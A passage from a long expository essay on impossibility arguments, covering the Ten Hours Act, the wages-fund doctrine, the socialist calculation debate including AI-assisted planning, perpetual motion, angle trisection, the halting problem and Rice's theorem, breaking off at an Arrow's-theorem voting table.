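The Preston results helped change the mind of Leonard Horner, the factory inspector for the Manchester district. In 1837 Horner had doubted Senior's profit figures but agreed that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences". By 1844 he was working with the campaigners.

Both sides chose their figures to suit their case. The Ashworths put fixed costs at 3.9 pence per pound of yarn, while the reformers' figures implied about 0.3 pence. Toms and Shepherd estimate 1.9 pence from the Ashworths' own ledgers. Their earlier paper, *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution* (2013), suggested that Senior's argument carried weight because people understood fixed costs poorly. By 2017 they had concluded that the mill owners on both sides understood these costs well and knew how much depended on the assumptions.

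### After the Ten Hours Act

Senior could have found a counterexample in Lancashire. His calculation implies that a mill working a ten-hour day must lose money, but John Fielden, one of the leading manufacturers in the campaign, wrote in 1836 that his family's mills had long worked those hours.

Fielden took charge of a new bill in 1847, and it passed both houses of Parliament with large majorities (Gash 1973, *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*). From May 1848 it limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day. People generally expected this to limit how long the machines ran too, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. Some owners got round the limit by working women and children in relays. Parliament closed most of that loophole in 1850, in exchange for a slightly longer week of 60 hours.

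By Senior's method, mills on a 60-hour week should have been losing money. A factory inspector pointed out in 1855 that, if the calculation had been correct, every cotton mill in the country would have run at a loss since 1850. The industry instead kept growing. In the samples of cotton firms that Toms and Shepherd examined, the average return on capital was 6.6 per cent in 1836–47 and 11.8 per cent in 1849–60.

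These figures show that the industry could make good profits on about ten hours a day, which Senior had ruled out. They don't show that shorter hours raised profits, because the earlier period included a severe slump and the samples cover only part of the industry. Marx credits Senior with later supporting factory legislation energetically.

Senior had also predicted that higher costs would raise prices and shift the export trade to foreign mills. This forecast about competition was more reasonable than his "last hour" argument, but it was also wrong, at least on the scale he feared. DeLong notes in *Senior's 'last hour'* that the industry did not go bankrupt, and attributes the blunder to Senior's failure to see that working capital falls when hours do.

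### The wages fund

Ricardo's example of the machine assumed that wages come out of a stock set aside in advance. Later economists built this assumption into the wages-fund doctrine and used it against trade unions. *The Wages Question*, an attack on the doctrine by the American economist Francis Walker, states it clearly. Employers have a certain sum for wages at any given time, and the workers receive all of it and nothing more. Therefore

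average wage = wages fund ÷ number of workers

Suppose the wages fund is £20 million and there are a million workers, who earn £20 a year each. If a union wins £30 a year for 100,000 of them, its members take £3 million. The other 900,000 have to share £17 million, so their pay drops below £19. On this reasoning, a union can raise its members' pay only by lowering other workers' pay, and wages in general can rise only if employers save more or there are fewer workers.

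If "fund" means the total that employers end up paying, the equation is true by definition and doesn't limit wages. If the union members get £30 and everyone else still gets £20, the total becomes £21 million and the average £21.

This is impossible only if employers set the fund before anyone bargains and can't increase it afterwards. That is a claim about what employers do, and it may be false. The doctrine seemed certain because its supporters used "fund" in both senses, the first to make the equation undeniable and the second to make it a limit. A football team's average score is its goals divided by its matches, but that doesn't mean an extra goal in May must reduce its goals in June.

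Senior reasoned in much the same way. A mill's output is its hours multiplied by its output per hour, and its profit is its sales minus its costs. These identities alone don't determine how profit changes when hours fall, so Senior assumed that output per hour and costs would stay constant. People who believe in a lump of labour assume the same about the total amount of work. They all treat a quantity that can change as fixed, and their conclusions then follow by arithmetic.

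This reasoning works when something holds the quantity fixed. If a government gives a school £1 million for salaries and forbids it to spend more, hiring extra teachers will lower the highest average salary it can pay. Supporters of the argument about unions needed a similar reason why employers could not spend more on wages, and they didn't have one.

### Thornton's attack and Mill's withdrawal

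In the 1860s critics began to deny that the wages fund existed. *Wages and Capital*, a history of the doctrine by the economist Frank Taussig, describes an early attack by Francis Longe, but William Thornton reached more readers with his 1869 book *On Labour*. Thornton argued that no individual employer has a fixed sum that must go on wages, because an employer can spend more or less depending on the price of labour and the prospects for trade. If no single employer has a fixed fund, he reasoned, employers as a whole don't have one either.

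Thornton also argued that supply and demand may not settle a price. Suppose one buyer on the beach at Hastings would pay 20 shillings for a hundredweight of fish, and nobody else would pay more than 18. The fish sells for 20 shillings if the seller starts high and comes down, but it may sell for 18 if the same buyers start low and bid upwards.

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, whose own textbook taught the wages-fund doctrine, reviewed the book in "Thornton on Labour and Its Claims", published in the *Fortnightly Review*. He thought the fish example showed that the law of supply and demand was incomplete, though still true. Where several prices would balance supply and demand, the price depends on who names it and who can wait longer. Mill considered such cases very rare in large markets for goods but important for labour. Employers usually name the wage, and a worker without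 savings can't hold out for long. A union can help workers hold out until a strike costs the employer more than a rise would.

Mill then rejected the fixed fund. Economists had separated an employer's capital, which pays wages, from his income, which he lives on. Mill called this distinction imaginary, because the employer pays wages and his own living expenses out of the same means. Suppose he has £10,000 left after paying for materials and upkeep, and spends £8,000 on wages. If a union wins a 10 per cent rise, he can find the extra £800 by saving less or living more cheaply. The real limit on wages is the point at which a further rise would ruin him or make him give up the business.

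Mill concluded that the doctrine that unions can't raise wages "is deprived of its scientific foundation, and must be thrown aside". He kept two weaker claims, that employers can't pay out more than they have and that wages fall, other things being equal, when more people compete for work. In his view, whether a union should press for a rise was now a question of prudence and social duty.

Even after withdrawing the doctrine, Mill left it in the 1871 edition of his textbook, explaining that the new debate was not yet ripe for a general treatise. Donoghue, in *The Early Economic Writings of William Thomas Thornton*, writes only that Thornton's attack "allegedly" prompted the change of mind. Thornton had trouble giving up the idea himself. *Thornton Hatches a "Who?"* (2014) cites a reviewer who noticed in July 1869 that Thornton had gone back to relying on the fund he was attacking.

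Others defended weaker versions of the wages-fund argument. John Elliott Cairnes argued in 1874 that the fund depends on a country's capital, its industries and the profit that investors expect. A union might force wages up for a while, but lower profits would then discourage investment and bring wages down again. This is a better argument than one that simply divides a fixed sum among workers, because it gives a reason the fund might shrink. But it depends on how much investment falls when profits fall, which nobody can work out from definitions.

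Taussig defended the idea that wages are limited by the supply of goods instead of money. Workers live on food, clothing and fuel that were mostly produced earlier. If every employer doubled wages in March, the country would still have only last year's grain and whatever it could import until the next harvest. This limits how fast real wages can rise, especially in a poor country where most spending goes on bread. But the limit applies to total consumption, so workers can still gain at the expense of employers and landowners. The limit can also rise if the next harvest is larger.

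## Economic planning without markets

The wages-fund doctrine lost its authority once economists asked what was supposed to keep the fund fixed. Half a century later, with communists in power in Russia, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises tried to show from first principles that a socialist economy could not be rational. He argued that planners who had abolished private ownership could not choose sensibly between ways of producing things, because they would have no prices to compare. His argument started what economists call the socialist calculation debate.

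### A dam or a coal-fired power station

Mises's argument, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), has four steps:

1. Under socialism the community owns all the goods used to make other goods, such as machines, mines and steel. Nobody can buy or sell them, so there is no market for them.
2. Without a market, these goods have no prices.
3. Without prices, planners have no common unit in which to add up the cost of producing something.
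4. Planners who can't add up costs can't tell which of two methods is cheaper, so they can't produce rationally.

He conceded that consumer goods could still have prices, since citizens might swap their rations, perhaps five cigarettes for a cigar. He also allowed that planners might know exactly which goods people needed most. He accepted that a household can manage without prices, because one person can follow all the work from start to finish, and that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without them too.

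One of his examples was the choice between generating electricity from a river and generating it from coal. Suppose engineers tell the planners that either would produce the same amount of power.

| | Dam | Coal-fired power station |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 40,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Coal | none | 50,000 tonnes |
| Labour | 500,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| Cost with cement at £5 a tonne | £700,000 | £825,000 |
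| Cost with cement at £20 a tonne | £1,300,000 | £900,000 |

The last two rows assume that coal costs £10 a tonne and labour £1 an hour. The dam is the better choice if cement costs less than about £8.57 a tonne, and the coal-fired station is better if it costs more. In a market, the price of cement depends on what other buyers would pay for it, including house-builders who would have to go without. Planners who know only the tonnes and hours can't tell which to build.

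Some socialists proposed using hours of labour as the common unit. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make, including one hour to produce each unit of raw material. The first uses two units of the material and the second uses one. If the material is scarce, society gives up more to make the first good, but the labour count is the same for both. Planners would also have to invent a rate for converting skilled hours into unskilled ones.

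Mises expected factories to keep running under socialism. "The wheels will turn, but will run to no effect," he wrote, and the authorities would decide by decree whether to build a new railway, using "vague estimates". He still concluded that a socialist state could have "no economy whatsoever" in his sense of the term, which required rational calculation.

The first step contains a hidden premise, that only private owners can form a market. Mises considered a publicly owned coal syndicate that sells to a publicly owned iron syndicate, and asserted that no price could form unless each syndicate owned its means of production. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, searched two of Mises's main works for an argument for this claim and found none. Denis thinks separate control is enough, so managers of public firms could bid against each other for steel as long as each made decisions for only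 one firm.

Denis is a little hard on Mises, who did give a reason why owners behave differently. Mises argued that a manager without property bears only moral responsibility for losses, while an owner feels them directly. But this is a claim about how salaried managers behave, and it doesn't follow from the definition of socialism.

### Equations and trial prices

In 1908, twelve years before Mises wrote, the Italian economist Enrico Barone built on work by Vilfredo Pareto to express the relations between the values of different goods as a system of equations. To find out what cement is worth to house-builders, for example, planners need to know what bricks and timber are worth, which depends on the value of fuel and transport, and eventually on cement again. In Barone's equations, the output of each good has to match what people want at its price, and the price has to match the cost of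 production. He showed that a socialist ministry would have to satisfy the same equations as a competitive market. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe how economists after the Second World War took this as an answer to Mises.

Barone's result shows that planners could in principle find suitable prices without a market, but not that they could do it in practice. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins and Mises's former colleague Friedrich Hayek objected that the task was so large that people's wants and the available techniques would change before planners could collect the data and solve the equations. Denis quotes Hayek's 1935 admission that the mathematical solution was "not an impossibility in the sense that it is logically contradictory". Hayek instead called it "humanly impracticable and impossible".

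The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered between 1936 and 1938 that nobody needed to solve the equations on paper. A planning board would announce a price for every capital good. It would tell managers to choose the cheapest method at those prices, and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus, repeating this until supply matched demand. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

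Lange's method can cause shortages while the prices are still wrong. Suppose the board sets cement at £5 a tonne, and builders ask for 120,000 tonnes when the kilns can supply only 80,000. The board will raise the price next time, but for now a third of the order goes unfilled. Work stops on half-built dams, and the factories waiting for their electricity stand idle. In a market the cement goes to whoever will pay the most, so production can continue while prices adjust. Cottrell and Cockshott favour planning, but they accept this objection and think a planned economy needs a complete, consistent plan before production starts.

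In 1945 Hayek made a different argument, which has lasted better than the one about equations. He wrote that the data for the whole society are never "given" to a single mind. One person knows about a lorry that will return half empty, and another about surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. People can't put all such knowledge into words, and much of it is useless by the time it reaches central planners. A market lets people act on what they know without reporting it.

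The economist Don Lavoie later added that some of the data planners need do not exist until somebody experiments. Nobody knows what a new process will cost before a firm has tried it. Cottrell and Cockshott agree that experiments are necessary but see no reason why only capitalists could run them. They suggest dividing a public innovation budget between several agencies, so that an inventor rejected by one can apply to another. Their proposal answers the claim of impossibility, although public agencies might still be worse than investors at deciding which experiments to fund and when to stop them.

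### From "impossible" to "impracticable"

According to the standard post-war account, Mises said that rational planning was impossible, Barone's equations showed that it was possible, and Hayek and Robbins retreated to the claim that it was impracticable. Lange then appeared to have shown that it was practicable.

Lavoie denied that there had been a retreat. He argued that Lange and his allies were explaining how to find the right prices when wants and techniques do not change, a case Mises had expressly conceded, while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy could keep up with continual change.

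The economist Joseph Salerno goes further in a postscript to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. He accepts that Hayek and Robbins weakened the argument, and calls their concession "fateful and wholly unwarranted", but holds that Mises never made that concession and that Mises's original claim still stands. Salerno argues that even if all the data stopped changing and the planners knew everything, they would inherit machines and skills that didn't suit the new conditions. They would have to plan years of adjustment, during which the available resources would keep changing.

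This is a problem of size. Planners who know everything can treat a tonne of cement this year and a tonne next year as different goods, and look for the best plan covering all the years at once. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for such problems, now called linear programming, which finds the largest weighted total of outputs that a given set of resources can produce. It also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the total would rise with one more unit of that resource. The shadow price of cement is the figure the planners lacked when choosing between the dam and the coal-fired station, and they can calculate it without anyone buying or selling cement.

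Salerno's own reasons concern what "a single human mind" can survey, and Mises wrote that one man's mind is too weak for the task. A computer need not have the same limits. The obstacle is therefore computation if planners have all the data, or the problem Hayek described if they don't, and neither makes planning logically impossible. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly finds that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

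So the argument weakened, although Mises never changed his position. Denis suggests that even Mises is best read as describing an extreme difficulty, since Hayek took him to mean that the waste might leave a socialist country unable to feed its existing population. This reading makes Mises's claim more reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his repeated and unqualified use of "impossible".

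### Ten million products

The Soviet economy had about ten million distinct products, or twelve million by a later count. Cottrell and Cockshott considered how long it would take to calculate the total labour needed to make each one, including the labour needed to make its inputs.

The difficulty is that products are used to make each other. Suppose a tonne of coal takes 2 hours of work and 0.01 tonnes of steel, while a tonne of steel takes 10 hours and 2 tonnes of coal. Counting only direct work gives 2 hours for coal and 10 for steel. Using those figures to add the work that went into the inputs gives 2.1 and 14, and repeating the step with the new figures gives 2.14 and 14.2. After a few more rounds the figures settle at about 2.14 and 14.29.

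The table gives their estimates for *n* = 10 million products, on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s.

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations exactly | *n*³ | 1.5 million years |
| 20 rounds of approximation | 20*n*² | 3 years |
| The same, skipping ingredients a product doesn't use | 20 × 100*n* | 17 minutes |

The last step matters most because most products are not direct inputs to one another. Bread, for example, isn't made from ball bearings or ink. If the average product has 100 direct inputs, the computer can skip nearly all possible pairs of products.

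Planners can use the same kind of calculation to work out how much coal and steel the country must produce in total to deliver a chosen set of final goods. Cottrell and Cockshott would sell those goods to consumers at prices that balance supply and demand. If a shirt that takes two hours to make sells for the equivalent of three, planners would schedule more shirts in the next plan. They think Mises was too quick to reject labour time because of its defects, since he accepted that money prices had defects too. This is fair, but labour time doesn't reflect the scarcity of materials such as cement, which could be a serious defect in a country that builds dams.

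The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, is much less optimistic. His essay is about finding the *best* plan by linear programming, whereas Cottrell and Cockshott's 17 minutes are for checking a plan in which every product already has a fixed recipe. For *n* variables and *m* constraints, the best guarantee Shalizi cites for the number of steps is proportional to

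(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) *n*² log(1/*ε*)

where *ε* is the error the planners will tolerate. If *m* grows along with *n*, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5, and a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. Settling for a rougher answer hardly helps, because *ε* appears only inside a logarithm.

In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with about 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations the problem has 12 billion variables, and computing a single plan would take about a thousand years even on that assumption.

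This barrier is less solid than it sounds. The formula gives an upper limit on the time needed for any linear programme of a given size, and real economies may be easier than the worst case. Shalizi is right that the problem doesn't split into independent parts, since every industry needs labour, but Cottrell and Cockshott's shortcut requires only that most products have few direct ingredients. The largest computers are also at least a million times as fast as a desktop machine of 2012. If the work could be divided perfectly among their processors, which it can't, a thousand years would shrink to about nine hours. But a plan that also distinguished goods by date, with a million combinations of place and time instead of a thousand locations, would take more than 30 billion times as long.

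Shalizi's other objections don't depend on the speed of computers:

- Many activities have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and problems with costs like these are generally intractable.
- Factory managers lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and there is no good mathematical remedy.
- Somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. Citizens disagree about such things, no voting procedure is fully satisfactory, and nobody has opinions about 12 million products.

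Markets also have trouble with fixed costs, which tend to produce monopolies. No market solves Barone's equations exactly, and Shalizi notes that computing the right prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as computing the plan. Rejecting planning merely because planners can't find the optimum would therefore mean rejecting market economies too. Both systems are imperfect, and we can't tell which is better from computational complexity alone.

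### Planning with AI

Hayek's argument about knowledge depends on what people can record and transmit, and AI may change that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can use, and also lets the head office process more of it. In their model a head office deals with *N* branches but can keep track of only *K*. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's efforts by *λ*, and a manager working alone gets a fraction *α* of the uncoordinated return. Central ownership is sure to be more productive if

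*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

If the head office of a chain of 100 cafés with *α* = 0.2 can follow only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply returns about sixfold before the condition holds. If AI lets it follow all 100, an improvement of just over 20 per cent is enough.

This model describes firms. A café chain buys its flour at market prices and can see whether it has made a profit, so the model doesn't test Mises's claim about an economy without such prices. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that conclusions about firms apply to command economies and points out that knowledge can also move away from the centre. A café owner with a good AI system might forecast demand without help from a head office.

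Followers of Mises think all this misses the point. Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) contrasts Amazon, which succeeds in planning for hundreds of millions of people, with tiny socialist Estonia, where planning failed. It concludes that the obstacle is the lack of property rights, not the amount of knowledge. Amazon is indeed poor evidence for socialism, because it buys and sells in markets. But Estonia is not a clean test of small-scale planning either, because Moscow made many of the important decisions when Estonia was part of the Soviet Union.

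In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI makes planning within firms and governments more effective, but argues that prediction differs from discovery. A model trained on past sales can estimate how many umbrellas people will buy next week, but it has less relevant data when the product is new. And if managers gain by understating what their factories can make, their reports will mislead a model just as they misled Soviet officials.

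A simulation has also compared a planner with a market. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, built artificial economies with 150 industries and scored each system on failings such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for an improved one. The result is very weak evidence about real economies because the design favours the planner in several ways, which Fernández Salguero acknowledges. The planner used the table of which industries supply which, while the simulated firms didn't. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms, and the program fixed the planner's score for rights violations at zero.

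### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union ran its economy by central planning from the first five-year plan in 1928 until shortly before the country broke up in 1991. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1928 to over a third in 1973, then fell to under a third by 1990. The country industrialised and put the first satellite into orbit, but it suffered a terrible famine in the early 1930s and decades of shortages.

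Soviet planners never came close to the calculations Cottrell and Cockshott describe. *Optimizing things in the USSR* recounts how they allocated materials with balance sheets they worked out by hand. Their first model of how industries supply each other, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.

The results often resembled what Mises had expected. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, identifies allocation as the main problem. Good factories stalled because they couldn't get parts. Salerno describes new tractors rusting beside unharvested grain because they lacked fuel or drivers. Incentives made things worse, since managers judged on the number of products they made did better with ten million bad ones than with slightly fewer good ones.

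The Soviet economy also had more access to markets than its official design suggests. Planners could see world prices and copy foreign methods, and communist countries based prices for trade among themselves on past world prices. Factories employed fixers to barter for missing supplies. Peasants sold food from private plots, which took up a few per cent of the farmland and produced roughly a quarter of farm output.

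Supporters of planning can point out that the Soviet economy, which Mises thought could not work rationally, lasted six decades and for much of that time grew faster than the American one. In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the collapse discredits Soviet planning, which had its own faults, but not other kinds. Mises's supporters can point to the waste and the collapse, and say that the system lasted as long as it did only because it borrowed prices from its capitalist neighbours.

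Mises had already made a version of that last defence in 1920, when he wrote that state enterprises in a market society can calculate because they have market prices all around them. Salerno extends it to whole countries, so that only a socialist state covering the entire world would be a proper test. But if the Soviet Union doesn't count as a test because it wasn't fully socialist, then neither its successes nor its failures are evidence about Mises's claim.

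Mises was wrong that planning without a market for capital goods is impossible in principle, because shadow prices can do what he thought only market prices could. He correctly predicted, before the first five-year plan, that planners in practice would waste resources on a huge scale. It is less clear that he was right about the cause. Missing prices help to explain the idle tractors, but so do false reports, badly chosen targets and a dictatorship that punished people for bad news. Separating these causes would require an economy run with honest data, fast computers and no market prices to copy, and nobody has yet run one.

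## Impossibility theorems in mathematics, physics and voting

Mises was wrong to call rational planning impossible in principle, but some impossibility arguments have no known counterexamples. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, found a way to trisect every angle with a straightedge and compass, or written a program that can tell whether any given program will stop. These results have lasted partly because they rule out less than people tend to think.

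### Perpetual motion

Around 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhāskara II described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever, driven by mercury shifting inside its spokes. Later inventors tried to keep a wheel turning with hinged weights that swing outwards on the falling side and fold inwards on the rising side. The weights on the falling side have more leverage because they are farther from the axle, but there are always more weights on the rising side, so the two sides balance.

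Conservation of energy makes it unnecessary to check the leverage in every new design. A one-kilogram weight loses 9.8 joules of potential energy when it drops one metre, and lifting it back takes 9.8 joules whatever path it follows. After a full turn every weight is back where it started, so gravity has added no energy and friction has removed some. The wheel must therefore slow down and stop. This argument doesn't depend on the spokes, hinges or mercury, so it also applies to wheels that nobody has designed yet.

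Conservation of energy also rules out perpetual motion machines that use magnets. John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century Bishop of Chester, proposed a magnet at the top of a ramp that would pull an iron ball up the slope until the ball fell through a hole and rolled back to the start. To fall, the ball has to move away from the magnet, which takes as much energy as the magnet supplied on the way up.

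Conservation of energy would allow a ship to take in seawater, use its heat to turn the propellers and drop ice over the stern. Cooling a tonne of water by one degree Celsius releases about 4.2 million joules, so the ship would never run short of fuel. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, because an engine can keep turning heat into work only if it passes some of the heat to something colder. Kelvin ruled out such engines in 1851. In the same paper, he credited the German physicist Rudolf Clausius with the claim that no self-acting machine can move heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help, and noted that each claim follows from the other. If the ship's engine worked, it could drive an ordinary refrigerator, and the two together would be a machine of the kind Clausius ruled out.

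The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris gave up on perpetual motion before physicists had established either the first or second law of thermodynamics. On 3 May 1775 it voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. The minute mentions only circle-squaring, but Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reports that the ban also covered angle trisection and perpetual motion. The immediate cause was a paper by la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who had calculated that π is 256/81 by defining a square root as one eighth of the original quantity.

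The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686. It said that over 70 years of experience had shown that refuting them was useless, that people wrongly believed governments had promised rewards for a solution, and that the obsession had ruined families. Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, had offered a large sum to anyone who refuted his solution, and a court had to make him pay. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the danger, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably.

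On perpetual motion, the Academy argued that a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. This is close to conservation of energy, which physicists did not establish until the 1840s. In 1775 nobody had proved that trisecting every angle or squaring the circle was impossible either. The Academy was right about all three, but it was relying mainly on a long record of failure.

The linking premise in the energy argument is that every force a machine might use conserves energy. Physicists have had several reasons to doubt this. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, with no visible source. The heat came from energy stored in atomic nuclei, which is gradually used up. In the 1920s some energy seemed to vanish during radioactive decay, and Niels Bohr was willing to abandon the conservation law.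 In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

Physicists also have a theoretical reason to expect new forces to conserve energy. Emmy Noether proved that, in physical theories of the usual mathematical form, energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time. A machine that created energy would therefore require a much bigger change in physics than the discovery of another force.

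Some machines seem to run without a source of energy. James Cox built a clock in the 1760s that wound itself using changes in air pressure. Charles Redheffer exhibited a supposed perpetual motion machine in New York in the 1810s, until an engineer noticed its uneven sound and found a man turning a crank on the floor above. The US Patent Office rarely requires a working model of an invention, but it does for perpetual motion machines.

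Together, the two laws rule out a machine that does work indefinitely with no supply of energy, or using only heat from surroundings at a single temperature.

### Trisecting an angle

Wantzel proved in 1837 that the Academy was right about trisection. His proof turns the geometry into algebra. A straightedge draws a line through two known points, and a compass draws a circle with a known centre and radius. New points appear where these lines and circles cross, and finding each crossing requires solving at most a quadratic equation. Starting from a length of 1, one can therefore construct only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots.

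Trisecting an angle of 60° means constructing one of 20°, which would also give a length *x* equal to cos 20°. Since cos 3*θ* = 4 cos³ *θ* − 3 cos *θ*, and cos 60° is ½,

8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, so it doesn't break down into simpler equations with whole-number coefficients. Wantzel showed that if a constructible length solves an equation that can't be broken down, the highest power in the equation must be 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. Here the highest power is 3, so nobody can construct an angle of 20°. Some other angles, including a right angle, are easy to trisect.

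With two marks on the straightedge, the following method, which historians credit to Archimedes, trisects an angle of 60° exactly:

1. Call the angle *AOB*, with *A* and *B* at equal distances from *O*. Draw a circle around *O* that passes through both.
2. Extend the line *AO* backwards through *O* and out of the far side of the circle.
3. Make two marks on the straightedge, as far apart as the circle's radius.
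4. Keep the straightedge on *B* and move it until one mark, *D*, is on the circle and the other, *C*, is on the extended line outside the circle.

The angle at *C* is a third of *AOB*. Since *CD*, *DO* and *OB* all have the same length, triangle *CDO* has the same angle, *α*, at *C* and *O*. The angle *ODB* lies outside this triangle and equals the sum of those two angles, 2*α*. Triangle *DOB* also has two equal sides, so its angle at *B* is 2*α* as well. *AOB* lies outside triangle *COB* and equals the sum of the angles at *C* and *B*, which is 3*α*.

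Wantzel's rules exclude the fourth step, in which the user adjusts the straightedge until both marks fit. A draughtsman who keeps to the rules can still get very close to a third of an angle, because halving angles is easy and ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to ⅓. For an angle of 60°, the first five terms come within about a fiftieth of a degree of the exact third.

Wantzel proved that no method can trisect every angle exactly in a finite number of steps with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

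### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's theorem of 1936 is also about what a fixed set of tools can do, but his tools include every possible computer program. The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing's result has a short proof:

1. Suppose someone has written a program *H* that always solves the halting problem correctly, for any program *p* and any input *x*.
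2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. When *D* receives the text of a program *p*, it uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, *D* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *D* stops.
3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have answered no, which was wrong. If *D* runs forever, *H* must have answered yes, which was also wrong.

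So *H* can't exist, and the halting problem is undecidable. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's theorem.

Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes Rice's theorem as a generalisation of Turing's. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

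Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program doubles every number. For any program *p* and input *x*, we could write a program *T* that receives a number *y*, runs *p* on *x*, ignores the result and then outputs 2*y*. *T* doubles every number if *p* stops on *x*, and never outputs anything if *p* runs forever. Running the checker on *T* would therefore solve the halting problem for *p* and *x*, which no program can do for every *p* and *x*, so no such checker can exist.

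The same construction works for any other property that a program with no output lacks, with some program that has the property in place of the doubling step. If a program with no output has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of AGI in general. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita notes that an algorithm can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

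Turing's machines also have unlimited memory, while a real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. This makes the halting problem solvable in principle for every real computer, but the method is useless in practice because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

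A more practical approach is to let the checker return "don't know". It can then look for a whole number that gets smaller every time the program repeats a loop and can't fall below zero. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The second number always falls, so the program must stop.

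Microsoft's Terminator searched automatically for arguments that a program terminates. Other tools, such as AProVE, do the same, and researchers compare them in regular competitions where a tool may output yes, no or maybe.

Some very short programs are hard to analyse. One takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating until it reaches 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps. Lothar Collatz asked in 1937 whether the program stops for every starting number, and mathematicians had found no proof more than 80 years later.

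Programmers can also avoid the problem by using a language in which every program stops. Linux lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system, but only after a checker has established that they will finish. Lean normally accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only with a proof that the calls will end. Such checkers sometimes reject programs that would have stopped.

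These languages also can't express their own interpreters, programs that run any program in the language, even though such an interpreter would always stop. If one of the languages could, someone could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, the new program would have to output a number one greater than its own output, which is impossible.

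Undecidability can also lead to discoveries. No algorithm can tell, for every set of shapes, whether copies of them can cover an infinite floor without gaps. A mathematician commenting on *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* points out that this implies some sets can cover the floor only in patterns that never repeat. Otherwise, a program could settle the question for every set, which no algorithm can do, by searching until it found either a repeating pattern or an area too large for the shapes to cover. Mathematicians found such sets, and physicists later found materials with a similar structure, called quasicrystals, although people had thought that all ordered matter must repeat.

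Turing's theorem shows that no single program can solve the halting problem correctly for every program and input. Rice's theorem shows the same for every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Even with only three voters and three options, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent group ranking. The US Forest Service worked around the theorem in the Shoshone National Forest.

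| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

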